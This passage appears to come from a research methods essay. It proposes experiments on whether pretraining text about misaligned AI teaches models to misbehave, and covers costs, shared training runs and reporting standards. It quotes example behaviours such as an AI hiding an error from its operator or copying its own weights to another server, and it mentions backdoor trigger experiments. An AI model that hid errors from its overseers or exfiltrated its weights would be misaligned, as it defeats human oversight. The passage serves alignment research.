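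Even comparing aligned with misaligned documents does not rule out other explanations, because the documents differ in wording and reasoning as well as in what the AI chose. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a similar limitation. It reuses documents from Tice and colleagues' collection to train a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and compares them with a corpus describing the people who use AI. The two corpora also differ in genre, scenario and the models that wrote them, so the comparison does not isolate one factor.

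### A proposed token-level counterpart

The following design is a proposal, and no results exist for it. The hypothesis, written as a relation, is that an AI is the one who misbehaves in the text. The smallest edit that breaks this relation swaps the two labels to change who did it, so "The AI hid the error from the operator" becomes "The operator hid the error from the AI". The swap keeps the misbehaviour, the subject matter and the number of times each label appears.

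The pilot would use the misaligned-AI documents that Tice and colleagues added at the end of training. These documents are already known to have a large effect, and each should contain the relation, so editing can change almost all instances of it. Each arm would start from the same checkpoint and train on a billion tokens.

| Arm | Change to the documents | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Whether the published effect repeats |
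| Exchanged roles | The AI and a human swap labels | Whether it matters that an AI misbehaves |
| Invented name | A made-up word replaces the AI's label | Whether the behaviour follows the label |
| Other nouns swapped | An equal number of unrelated nouns change | Whether unnatural text affects the score |
| No added documents | Ordinary mid-training text takes their place | Whether extra training affects the score |

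If the hypothesis is right, the original documents should increase misaligned choices much more than the documents with exchanged roles. If both increase them equally, the model has probably learned to favour a kind of action regardless of who takes it. However, exchanging the roles also adds descriptions of people deceiving AIs. Replacing the AI's usual label with an invented name avoids this but makes that label rarer, so agreement between the two arms would be more convincing than either result alone.

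The researcher can also use the invented name to run a test within a single model, asking the same questions after telling the model that it is an AI and again after telling it that it is the invented entity. If behaviour follows the label, only the second prompt should produce many more misaligned answers. Tice and colleagues have some evidence that behaviour could follow a label in this way. They trained a model on stories about a virtuous character with a placeholder name, and when told it was that character, the model chose fewer misaligned options than the unfiltered model did. But they had also filtered AI documents out of its training text, which could explain part of the difference.

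The main practical problem is that context can reveal the agent. An operator who "copied its own weights to another server" is still obviously an AI. Before training, the researcher should test whether a language model can identify the agent in each edited document with the labels hidden. The researcher would keep only the documents where the model fails to identify the agent, use that same set in every arm and report how many documents were removed.

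The main score would be the difference in log-probability between the two options, averaged over both orders. To check for wider effects, the researcher could give the model the same dilemmas in the role of a human employee and run general tests of ability. The general tests matter because adding synthetic documents throughout training lowered PIQA scores from 66% to about 55% in Tice and colleagues' experiments, although average scores across seven tests fell by no more than 4 points.

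A positive pilot would show that a model can learn misbehaviour from text about AI in particular, but not how much ordinary web text contributes. To measure that, the researcher would edit natural documents throughout mid-training, using Tice and colleagues' filter to find candidates and a language model to pick out sentences in which an AI does harm. One control would change the same number of AI labels in neutral sentences. Another arm would replace the same documents with text about AI that contains no misbehaviour, to compare token-level and document-level interventions directly. The dose in natural text is much lower than in the pilot, and the model would already have trained on 500 billion unedited tokens, so an effect near zero would be weak evidence that such text is harmless.

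### What the experiments cost

Dai and colleagues spent about 5,700 GPU-hours on the 275 small models in their grammar study, or about 21 per model. Each full run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 GPU-hours, more than three times the total for the grammar study, and cost around $35,000. Because their runs were so small, Dai and colleagues could use five starting points and several controls, while Tice and colleagues had to choose between more versions of the text and more runs of each.

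Starting from a late checkpoint narrows this gap. Tice and colleagues' figures work out to roughly 36 GPU-hours per billion tokens. Five runs of each of the five proposed arms would take about 900 GPU-hours in total. Editing natural text across all of mid-training would take about 1,800 GPU-hours per run, so three runs of each of four arms would take slightly more GPU-hours than one full training run.

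Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced costs differently, by running ten experiments in one training run. They retrained the smallest OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens, of which they changed 1.8%. The experiments included tests of invented facts, mathematical reasoning and hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Five of them repeated earlier studies, and all five reproduced the main findings. The model's general ability hardly changed. It answered 55.15% of 10,000 unrelated test questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for the original model.

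This only works if the experiments do not affect one another. To test for interference, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly continued training a partly trained model with about 1% of the text replaced by material from one experiment, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment, and then with all the material inserted together. To check the method, they also applied it to common benchmarks, which should interfere with one another. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on the related ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant interference between their own experiments, though the method did not suit one experiment on memorisation.

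The test is short, so it could miss interactions that build up over a full run. Bordt and Pawelczyk also warn that experiments may alter the model's general behaviour if they change much of the text, and may affect each other if they study similar behaviours. Shared runs therefore suit small edits far better than large removals. An edit to a few hundred facts could share a run with a study of verb agreement, but a filter that removes 9% of the corpus needs its own run.

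A shared run can also contain its own controls. A researcher studying 400 facts could apply the edit to 200 chosen at random and use the rest as a baseline, then swap the groups in a second run. A single broad behaviour such as misalignment cannot be split this way, because an edit affects every test question at once.

### What to report

Readers can judge an experiment only if they know how much relevant text the model trained on. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares synthetic documents that encourage compassion for animals with questions and answers on similar content. The model trained on documents learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens. The other learned from 0.19 million, because loss masking limited its training to the answers. A difference between the models could come from the format or from the 27-fold difference in relevant tokens, which a count of documents or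 examples would not show.

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Share of tokens, documents and relevant instances changed, the number of tokens the model learned to predict, and the length of the stretch | An edit can change few tokens but many documents |
| Divergence | The exact formula and its value, with separate counts for each possible answer | A square root makes a small shift look much larger, and an overall value can hide the loss of a name |
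| Topic mix | Shares by source, topic and format before and after, and what filled any gap | A matching rule can remove most of one subject while changing little of the whole corpus |
| Controls | How the researchers chose and matched the control text, with a score for every arm | A difference between two arms can come from an unexpected change in the control |
| Runs | The number of runs per version, what varied between them, their spread and any exclusions | Variation between prompts does not measure variation between training runs |
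| Off-target effects | Scores on related and unrelated tests, and loss on held-out text | A fall on every test suggests general damage to the model |
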